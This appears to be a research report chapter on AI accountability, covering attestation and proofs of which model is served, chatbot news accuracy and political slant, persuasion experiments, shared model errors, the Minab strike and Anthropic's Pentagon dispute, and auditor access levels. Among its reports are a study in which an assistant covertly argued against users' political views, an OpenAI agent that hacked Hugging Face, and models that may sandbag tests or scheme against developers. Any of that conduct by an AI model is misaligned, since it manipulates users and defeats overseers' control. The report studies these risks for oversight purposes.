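A provider can supply evidence with much less computation by running the model in a trusted execution environment, a part of a chip that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. When the program starts, the chip records a hash of the program's code, and the code can then record a hash of the weights it loads. The chip signs these hashes with a key that the manufacturer built in. The user checks the signature and compares the hashes with the ones the provider published. This procedure is called attestation. The model can run at close to its normal speed because the chip signs a short statement instead of proving every multiplication.

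Attestation can also cover the system prompt, the filters and the routing software, as well as the weights. If the hash includes them, the provider cannot change any of them without changing the hash, so users can tell that something has changed. To learn what the software does, they need the code or an auditor who has read it.

However, the user has to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted the key. The provider usually has physical access to the machines, or rents them from a company that does, so the company being checked may be the one best able to attack the chip. Only a few firms make suitable hardware, and a government checking what another country's AI companies were running might not trust a chipmaker based there. With a FlashProve proof, the user relies instead on mathematics and on software that anyone can inspect.

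*AViD Workshop 2026* lists another approach, in which a third party runs a request again on the claimed model and compares the results. This takes about as much compute as generating the original answer, far less than a FlashProve proof. But the third party needs access to the model's weights, along with the exact prompt and settings. Small differences in how chips round numbers can also make the results differ even when the provider ran the right model.

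### Checking a random sample

An auditor can detect substituted answers by checking only a random sample. If a provider substitutes 1% of its answers and the auditor checks 300 at random, the auditor has about a 95% chance of catching at least one substitution, because the chance that the sample contains none is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. The chance of detection falls quickly when substitutions are rarer.

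| Share of answers substituted | Chance that 300 checks catch at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 0.03% | 9% | About 10,000 |

The last row matches the scale of Anthropic's abandoned plan to secretly weaken some of Fable 5's answers. Even checking one of those answers might not have revealed the change if Anthropic had altered only the prompt.

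The calculation assumes that each check gives a definite result, which is true of cryptographic proofs but not of statistical comparisons of wording. It also assumes that the provider cannot predict which answers the auditor will choose. FlashProve makes this easier because the provider can generate a proof after sending the answer, so the auditor can wait for the answers before picking some at random. The auditor must count every missing proof as a failure. However, FlashProve is currently limited to 1,024 tokens, so a provider that substituted another model only in longer exchanges would never be caught.

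Random checks also keep the extra computing for proofs manageable. If a proof takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as an answer, proving one answer in 1,000 adds roughly 7% to 10% to the normal total. This estimate holds if the ratio for Maverick also applies to proprietary models and longer answers, the selected answers are of average length, and the provider proves them in efficient batches. It excludes memory, storage and sending the proofs.

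The number of checks needed depends on how rare the substitutions are and hardly at all on how many answers the provider sends. A regulator could get its 300 proofs from a service that answers a hundred million questions a day with negligible extra computation. Individual customers are harder to protect. A hospital that sends 500 questions a day and receives a proof for one in 1,000 would need 600 days to collect 300. It could pool its results with those of other customers, but this would not help much if the provider gave only that hospital the cheaper model.

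## How the models influence public discussion

Chatbots can influence public discussion through the facts they state, the way they frame contested issues, and the views they argue for. Unlike newspaper articles, which readers can discuss with each other because they all see the same text, a chatbot's answers are private and vary from user to user. Millions of people could therefore receive the same error or slant without anyone outside the company noticing a pattern.

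### How many people get news from chatbots

*AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports on a survey by the Reuters Institute at Oxford, which has followed six large countries since 2024. In those countries, 51% of respondents used an AI chatbot weekly, but only 9% used one for news, up from 3% in 2024. AI also reaches people who never open a chatbot, since 57% had seen or used an AI-generated answer in a search engine in the previous week.

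The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports a survey in which 10% of people used chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. The figure was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest, and only 1% of people called AI their main source of news. In Britain, the media regulator Ofcom found that one in five people used AI to access news (Ponsford, 2026, *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*). The surveys' results probably differ partly because their questions were different.

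These figures may understate the role of AI in public debate, because someone who asks a chatbot whether tariffs raise prices may not think of the answer as news. Simon reports that 38% of respondents had used AI to get information of some kind in the previous week. Three-quarters of those who used it for factual questions trusted the answers. But most people said they used AI because it was quick and easy, and only 21% said it was more reliable than other sources.

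Many users do not regularly check chatbots' answers. In a Reuters Institute survey across 27 countries, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, but only 4% said they always or often clicked through to the original source. Roughly half of these users therefore reported opening the source only sometimes or seldom.

### Accuracy of news answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran one of the largest tests of chatbots' answers about the news, described in the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions in 14 languages. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of fact from opinion, and whether the chatbot had added opinions that its source did not contain.

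The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, and at least a minor one in 81%. Sourcing was the most common significant problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a joke from a satirical radio programme as fact. It credited Radio France but linked to a video from a British newspaper.

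Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall figure falls from 45% to about 34%. Leaving sourcing aside, the journalists found significant problems in 47% of answers about the changing death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

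The broadcasters have a stake in the result, because they compete with chatbots for audiences and want more control over how AI companies use their work. Each also told the chatbots to use its own material where possible. Few ordinary users would do this, and it gave the chatbots more chances to misattribute something. The broadcasters did not put the same questions to a search engine or a human researcher, so the study doesn't show whether people would have been better informed without the chatbot. But the journalists knew the stories and could check whether a cited page supported a claim, which automated tests often do badly.

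The answers seem to have been improving. The BBC had run a similar test a few months earlier, and the share of the BBC's answers with significant problems fell from 51% in that test to 37% in this one. The chatbots also refused fewer questions, 0.5% instead of 3%. The EBU was still citing its 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), which suggests that it had no newer ones. All four services have changed their models since the test, so the 45% figure describes mid-2025 and is a poor guide to current error rates.

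Smaller tests from 2026 had mixed results. NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard, which rates news sites, tested chatbots and search engines on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo's *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (2026) reports that chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. The summaries' poor performance matters because so many people see them without choosing to use AI. In September, Reporters Without Borders found chatbots serving content from sanctioned Russian state outlets, according to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026). Both findings can be true, since a chatbot may reject a well-known falsehood but still cite a state outlet on another subject.

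### Measuring political slant

An accurate answer can still favour one side through its choice of facts, their order and its wording. Researchers measure political slant with questionnaires, paired prompts and human ratings, and the same model can look neutral on one measure and partisan on another.

Researchers can test a model's political views by asking it to agree or disagree with statements about matters such as taxes and abortion, then placing it on a political scale. This takes little effort, but few users ask a chatbot to choose between fixed answers. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, by Röttger and colleagues (2024), found that models gave different answers when they could reply freely, and that rewording the statements also changed the results.

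Researchers who use paired prompts ask a model to do the same task from opposite sides, such as writing one essay for a higher minimum wage and one against it. They then compare how readily and how well the model did each. Researchers who use human ratings show people the model's answers and ask which way the answers lean.

Tests of political slant can give different results because some measure how a model treats requests, others which opinions it states, and others how its answers come across. Suppose a model writes equally good essays for and against a carbon tax, agrees on a questionnaire that governments should tax pollution, and tells users that human activity causes global warming. The paired essay prompts show no slant, the questionnaire places the model on the left, and some raters may judge the statement about warming to be left-wing although it is accurate. A model can also score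 well on paired prompts by treating both sides equally even when the evidence strongly favours one.

OpenAI published its own evaluation, *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, in October 2025. The evaluation used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, ranging from neutral questions to emotionally charged ones from the left and the right. A model graded the answers for five faults, including presenting political opinions as the chatbot's own, covering only one side and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors, and that strongly charged liberal prompts affected objectivity the most. It also estimated from real traffic that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed any sign of political bias.

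The 0.01% figure may understate bias in political responses because it covers all ChatGPT responses, including recipes and computer code. About 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touch on politics, policy or social issues. If the share of ChatGPT's responses is similar, nearly 0.2% of its political responses could be biased. That rate is still low, but it depends on OpenAI's own definition of bias and on a grader that OpenAI chose.

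Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, from November 2025, tested models with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. It rated Gemini 2.5 Pro as even-handed in 97% of cases, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%. A Claude model did the grading, but it scored two rivals above Claude, so it did not obviously favour Anthropic.

For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), independent researchers Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had about 10,000 Americans, rather than models, judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Both Republicans and Democrats thought that most of the models leaned left. Instructing the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant. These findings are less favorable than the companies' own results but don't refute them, because a model can treat both sides' requests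 equally and still give answers that most readers place on the left.

Outsiders can rerun Anthropic's test on newer models, including those of its rivals, because the company released the prompts and grading instructions. They can also repeat the human ratings if they can pay enough people. OpenAI explained its five categories and gave examples, but it did not release the full set of prompts, and outsiders cannot check an estimate based on private conversations. Results obtained through an API may not match what people see in the app, and they can quickly go out of date, as xAI's changes to Grok's instructions showed.

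### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on political persuasion by chatbots, covering 19 models and 76,977 British adults. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for a set position, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the change in opinion with that of people who had no persuasive conversation.

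Models were most persuasive when they supplied a lot of information. They moved opinion by 10.6 points when instructed to use facts and evidence, compared with 8.3 points when simply instructed to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values worked less well. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average.

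Training had larger effects. In one method, a model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the one most likely to change the person's mind. This raised the effect of a small open-weight Llama model from about 6 points to 9, roughly matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without access to a leading company's model.

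Ordinary updates to a commercial model can also make it more persuasive. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version in a direct comparison. The researchers predicted a smaller gain, 3.2 points, from training a model with 100 times as much computing power as the largest model at the time. As far as is publicly known, OpenAI did not set out to make GPT-4o more persuasive, and outsiders could discover the change only by running an experiment.

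Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. The share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower for the newer version of GPT-4o than for the older one. When the researchers told the newer version to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt, almost 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

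The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. A Llama model told to make things up made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, a model that produces many claims quickly gets more of them wrong.

Further experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI's persuasiveness with that of ordinary members of the public, the top performers in a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice, and could win up to £1,000. The table shows the average shift in opinion compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

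| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | About 13 |

In the coaching, debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. The debaters matched the AI only when the researchers slowed it down and limited its messages to about 50 words instead of almost 300. The limit cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12, which fits the earlier finding about information.

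AI also persuaded people to donate real money. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between the share of false claims in a conversation and whether participants thought their partner had lied. When the researchers followed up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

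### Covert persuasion in everyday use

In all of these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a subject with an AI instructed to change their minds. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what might happen if a company secretly gave an everyday assistant such instructions. The researchers built a chatbot that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and 3,160 American voters spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version instructed to argue against their views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fit naturally into the conversation. The others used an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

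Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. The margin of error on the 1-point estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect could be zero. On a more sensitive measure based on three questions, the effect was small and just statistically significant.

The chatbot rarely had a chance to argue about basic income. Velez and colleagues chose the topic because it can come up in conversations about jobs, money or AI, but after five weeks only a third of the people in the covert group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to the app, but 40% of the group still never saw a mention, and the chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations. Other issues would have given it even fewer chances, since immigration came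 up in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%.

Rarity was only part of the reason. Participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest openings, but they were no more persuaded. A typical covert mention was 54 words long, compared with 212 words about basic income in the open conversation. If persuasion depends on the amount of information, as the British experiments suggest, such short mentions should have little effect.

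Timing partly explains the gap between 1 point and 21. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, while covert mentions could be weeks old by the final survey. Among participants who'd had an opening in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was about three times as large as in the whole group, though still under a third of the open conversation's. Velez and colleagues caution that this comparison doesn't prove cause and effect, because participants' own behaviour determined who was in the group. The British follow-up also suggests that much of the 21-point shift would have faded within months.

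Some people in the covert group noticed, and the group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and was slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues argue that a company would therefore risk losing customers, and that it would have to be more blatant to have a larger effect. But the differences were only about 0.13 points on a five-point scale, and the group did not trust the chatbot less or use it less during the experiment. Suspicion this mild might never lead to a public complaint, even among millions of users. Ordinary users could also be less alert than the participants, who knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material.

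The experiment tested one restrained instruction on one issue. Velez and colleagues accept that a company might get better results by training a model to be persuasive or by steering its choice of sources. They expect smaller effects on issues where people have firmer views, but add that even an effect of 1 point could matter in a close election.

### Data that only the companies have

The experiments showed that a chatbot can change people's minds in a conversation about politics, and that one covert instruction had little effect in everyday use. Chatbots made frequent mistakes in the 2025 news tests. Nobody has shown that a commercial chatbot has shifted public opinion on an issue or changed an election result, but nobody outside the companies has the data to rule it out. Chatbots may be slowly changing how millions of people understand an issue, but the existing studies could not have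 detected such a change.

Companies can publish useful figures without exposing anyone's conversations. Velez and colleagues report that Anthropic studied 250,000 American conversations with Claude from the last week of September 2026. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01%, or about 25 conversations, included a request for advice on how to vote. These figures suggest that Claude had few direct chances to sway voters. However, they cover only one company and one week, and do not show what Claude replied or what effect it had.

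To observe influence in real use, researchers would need several kinds of data that companies hold or could collect.

| Question | Data needed |
|---|---|
| How often do users raise political subjects? | A random sample of conversations, sorted by topic, without personal details |
| What did the chatbot tell them? | The replies, with the model version, system prompt and web sources behind each one |
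| Did users' opinions change? | Surveys of consenting users before and after, linked to their conversations |
| Did the chatbot cause the change? | Records of which users received an update and when, ideally in random order |

Releasing a new model to users in random order matters because people who ask a chatbot about politics differ from those who don't. If a company gives the model to a random tenth of its users a month before the rest, researchers can compare the two groups' opinions and attribute any lasting difference to the model. Companies already release some updates in stages, so the extra work would mostly be surveying users and protecting their privacy.

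Outside audits can provide some evidence of covert persuasion. Velez and colleagues point out that such persuasion has to appear in the chatbot's replies, so an auditor who regularly asks the same questions could notice when the answers become more political. This would work best for a slant that affects all users and poorly if a company targeted only some of them, because the auditor's test accounts might not be among those targeted.

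Detecting small effects also requires more participants than academics can usually afford. The final survey in the American experiment had 2,566 respondents and estimated the change in support with a standard error of 1.36 points. A similar experiment would need about 37,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 1 point at the usual significance level. Velez and colleagues had to build their own chatbot and pay people to use it, whereas OpenAI could recruit 37,000 people from a tiny fraction of its weekly users.

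## What happens when institutions depend on models they cannot inspect

Hospitals, banks, employers and armies now build commercial models into their work. They can usually query a model but not inspect it, and they rely on its developer to keep it running. When many organisations use the same model, they can make the same mistake at once or lose a service on the same day. When something goes wrong, each company in the supply chain may know too little to explain it.

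### Shared errors

Suppose five hospitals use five different services to check prescriptions, and each service gives a wrong answer 2% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong about the same prescription is 0.02⁵, or about three in a billion. If all five services use the same model, they can all be wrong together up to 2% of the time, about six million times as often. A pharmacist who checks with a second service may unknowingly be asking the same model again.

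Services built on different models can still share weaknesses. Suppose 2% of prescriptions are difficult for every model, and each of five services gets 60% of those wrong but only about 0.8% of the rest. Each service is then wrong about 2% of the time overall, and all five fail together on about 0.16% of prescriptions (0.02 × 0.6⁵), or one in 640. A buyer who compared only their individual error rates would not detect this overlap.

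*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using answers to multiple-choice questions from one set of 349 models and another of 71. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average in the set of 71, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the larger set, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random.

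Models from the same developer agreed more often, as did models of similar size. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two, so a company that bought both as a safeguard would have had no warning that their errors would match.

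These percentages probably overstate the problem somewhat. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would agree more often than chance. If the answer key is wrong, two models that give the correct answer count as sharing an error. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and multiple-choice questions are a limited guide to how models fail in longer tasks.

Shared errors also weaken the common safeguard of having one model check another's work. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

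The same team simulated hiring with 20 models that scored 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions. Each simulated employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have received no interview. When the employers used a mixture of models, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but a qualified person whom the models misjudged would have had few other places to apply.

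A second simulation limited each employer to one hire and let applicants choose between offers. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when every employer used the same model, because the applicants that model favoured had more offers to choose from. Employers hired the best people when they used the latest models, which made more similar errors but were more accurate, so using worse models for the sake of variety would lead to worse hires.

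Financial regulators worry about shared errors and shared suppliers. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of central banks, regulators and finance ministries, warned in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that widespread use of the same models and data could make banks' trading and lending decisions more alike. It also warned that financial firms rely on a few companies for chips, cloud computing and pretrained models. In October 2025 it reported that financial authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring these risks.

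### Sudden loss of service

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US export control order to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether they were inside or outside the country. Anthropic said the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls to establish users' nationality.

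The government's letter gave no details of its security concern, so customers could not judge how long the suspension would last. Access began to return on 1 July, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026). Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout. devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*, a guide for programmers, recommended switching to Claude Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 4.6 and keeping another company's model tested and ready.

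The damage was probably limited for most customers, because Fable 5 had been on general sale for only three days and few could have come to depend on it. An order against a model that hospitals had used for a year would be far more disruptive. A hospital can change the model's name in its software in minutes, but it then has to check that its instructions still work with the substitute and that the substitute's medical answers are good enough.

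Technical faults can also stop a service without warning. On 11 December 2024, OpenAI installed new monitoring software that overloaded the systems managing its servers. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT and the API were unavailable or badly degraded for more than four hours. A developer can also retire a model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users after complaints.

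### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed, according to Egypt Independent. US officials have told several news organisations that American forces were involved, but the government had not formally accepted blame by early July (Associated Press, 2026).

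The US military used Palantir's Maven Smart System in the campaign. Maven combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence in one program, where staff can plan a strike in minutes. It can suggest targets, help rank them and recommend weapons, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). It also uses language models, including Claude.

The best-documented failure happened years before the war and did not involve a language model. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that in 2019 an analyst noticed changes to a building listed as an Iranian naval facility and recorded them in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the site several times but never updated the database. It is unclear whether anyone used the military's optional procedure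 for checking the intelligence behind a target.

Accounts differ on how much AI contributed. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed human analysts. They said the site had probably been on a list compiled over decades, and a simple internet search could have revealed the school. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report that the targeting platform contained repeated warnings about outdated intelligence, which officials ignored for the sake of speed.

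Other reports give AI a larger role in the strike. An unreleased Pentagon review reportedly found that reliance on Palantir's system, old intelligence, and cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm all contributed, according to International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI can amplify an existing failure even when it did not produce the bad intelligence.

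These accounts are partly compatible. Maven may have processed a wrong database entry as designed, while its speed left people less time to notice the error. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind each target.

Claude's part is even less clear. Albergotti reports that it scans and summarises documents for Maven, while The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) reports that the Wall Street Journal listed "target identification" among Claude's uses in the Iran strikes. None of these reports establishes that Claude processed anything about the school.

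Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know whether Claude had been used in a strike on a school in Iran. He told Bloomberg in June that "we don't know exactly how these models were used" (Manson and Chang, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Doesn’t Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike*). He nevertheless said that the use had not broken Anthropic's rules, because a human makes the final decision (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). That may satisfy the wording of the rules, but without records Amodei could not know whether the person had time to check anything.

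To reconstruct Claude's part, an investigator would need the documents it received, the text it wrote, what Maven did with that text and what the operator saw. Anthropic made the model, Palantir made the software around it, and the military supplied the intelligence and chose the targets. Each could truthfully say that another party controlled the step in question. The public does not have a reliable list of the models involved. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the public learned the military had also used Grok in strikes on Iran through a government filing in a lawsuit about Musk's data centre.

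Uncertainty about the software does not excuse the commanders. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) places the strike in a series of American attacks on civilians, including one on a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's Maven project, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. The Pentagon has the authority and the records to investigate. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that investigators sent their findings to the regional command in April and that lawmakers demanded their release in July. The Pentagon had not published them by 26 November.

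### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Before the war with Iran, Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for surveillance in the United States or for autonomous weapons, according to CGTN (2026). President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred it from defence contracts. Yet US forces used Claude against Iran within hours of Trump's order. Olson reports that the Pentagon would need months to replace Claude because it had built the model so deeply into its systems.

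Anthropic challenged the government in two courts. A California judge blocked the wider federal ban in March, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend the Pentagon's label. According to MeriTalk, this meant Anthropic could keep working with other agencies but not with the Pentagon. Defence contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere, so a firm with both kinds of client had to keep the two kinds of work separate.

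The government's lawyers said in May that they feared "new red lines", meaning further limits Anthropic might impose on a system the military already relied on. Anthropic replied that an agency that does not trust a supplier can stop buying from it, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The government also argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would hardware, as quoted in NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

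The opacity argument has some merit, but it applies equally to Grok and every other large model, so it cannot explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic. In August, the California judge, Rita Lin, ruled the label unlawful. She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after applying it, which was inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The narrower case in Washington was still pending at the end of the month.

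### Remedies and their costs

An institution can reduce its dependence by arranging alternatives in advance and by demanding better terms from its suppliers, but each remedy deals with only some of the problems.

| Remedy | Shared errors | Loss of service | Lost responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second proprietary supplier | Helps if its errors differ | Helps if one company fails | Little help |
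| Open-weight fallback | Helps if its errors differ | Strong protection | Allows reruns of the exact model |
| Right to logs | Helps find errors afterwards | No help | Strong help if records cover the whole chain |
| Right to notice | No help | Helps with planned changes | Shows when the model changed |

A hospital with two suppliers has to pay to connect and test both models, and to test them again after every update. It should also test them on the same prescriptions to see how often both are wrong. If each model is wrong on 2% of prescriptions and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about two prescriptions in a test of 5,000. If both are wrong on 30, the second model is a much weaker check than its own accuracy suggests. A second American supplier also offers foreign customers limited protection against the US government, which could issue a similar order to both companies.

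If a hospital runs an open-weight model on its own machines, no supplier can switch it off. But the hospital has to buy or rent suitable hardware, employ people who can run the model, and provide its own safeguards. It may also have to accept weaker answers than a proprietary model would give. A cheaper option is to keep a small open-weight model for essential tasks during an outage and let other tasks wait.

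Useful logs would record the model version, the full input including any retrieved documents, the output, and what the human user did next. Investigators could use them to establish whether a warning appeared on someone's screen, though not why the model produced an answer. Logs cost money to store and can expose patients' data or military secrets. They also have to be kept long enough for an investigation. Anthropic requires 30 days' retention of customer data for Fable, mainly to study attacks on its safeguards, but investigators of the Minab strike were still working weeks later. An institution that may have to explain a decision a year later should keep its own copy of the logs.

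A notice period gives customers time to test a replacement before a supplier retires a model. It would not have helped on 12 June, when Anthropic received the order and began shutting off both models. Contracts also commonly excuse suppliers for interruptions caused by government orders, so a customer might not recover its losses.

Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm and therefore don't get them. Other buyers can ask for logs and notice, but a small hospital has little power to insist on them. Banks in the EU have some help from the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. It requires financial firms' contracts for critical computer services to include audit rights and notice periods, and requires the firms to plan how they would leave each supplier.

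## What evaluators can find at each level of access

A bank with a contractual right to audit its AI supplier still has to decide what to ask for, because it would learn different things from the model's replies to its prompts, a copy of the weights and an interview with the engineers. Outside access falls into four rough levels.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | A question it can settle | A question it cannot settle |
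|---|---|---|---|
| Public API | Replies to prompts | Does the service give dangerous advice in reply to this prompt? | Would any prompt produce dangerous advice? |
| Extended API | Extra outputs, such as token probabilities, or a version without safeguards | Did a filter refuse the request, or the model itself? | Is the model deliberately doing badly on a test? |
| Weights and internal computations | The model itself, to study or retrain | Can a little retraining bring back an ability that the developer tried to remove? | Did the company know about that ability before release? |
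| Documents, data and staff | Company records and interviews | Did the company's own testers report the fault? | Why did the model give a particular answer? |

### The case for deeper access

The argument that outsiders need more than the public API comes largely from Casper, Ezell and colleagues' *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). As far as was publicly known at the time, outside auditors of the leading proprietary models had worked with black-box access and a few documents. Google told the EU in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than reading its source code, such as checking its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

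Black-box testing can prove that a fault exists but not that there is none, because nobody can try every prompt. With the weights, an evaluator can calculate how small changes to a prompt would affect the output, and use this to search for failures instead of guessing. Researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way, by working on open-weight models. An evaluator can also retrain the model on a few harmful examples, which can undo its safety training almost entirely and show what it is still able to do.

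Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect examples of the model not pandering, but white-box access also allows the auditor to train a classifier to tell from the model's activations whether a user is liberal or conservative. If the classifier fails, the model is probably not adjusting its answers to the user's politics, though a better classifier might still succeed.

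Company records help evaluators decide what to test. If a developer paid an unrepresentative group of people to rate answers, for example, an evaluator can look for that group's biases. But Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that a million documents help an auditor no more than none. He said auditors primarily need access to people.

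Even unlimited access to a finished model would not show how the company trained it or used it internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests shortly before release could not have caught that year's Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI agent hacked a site for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) adds that a developer should be able to show that training did not reward a model for subverting its developer, and that the model never tried to do so during internal use. An outsider needs the company's records to check either claim. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it is trying to become an embedded evaluator.

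### Security and cost

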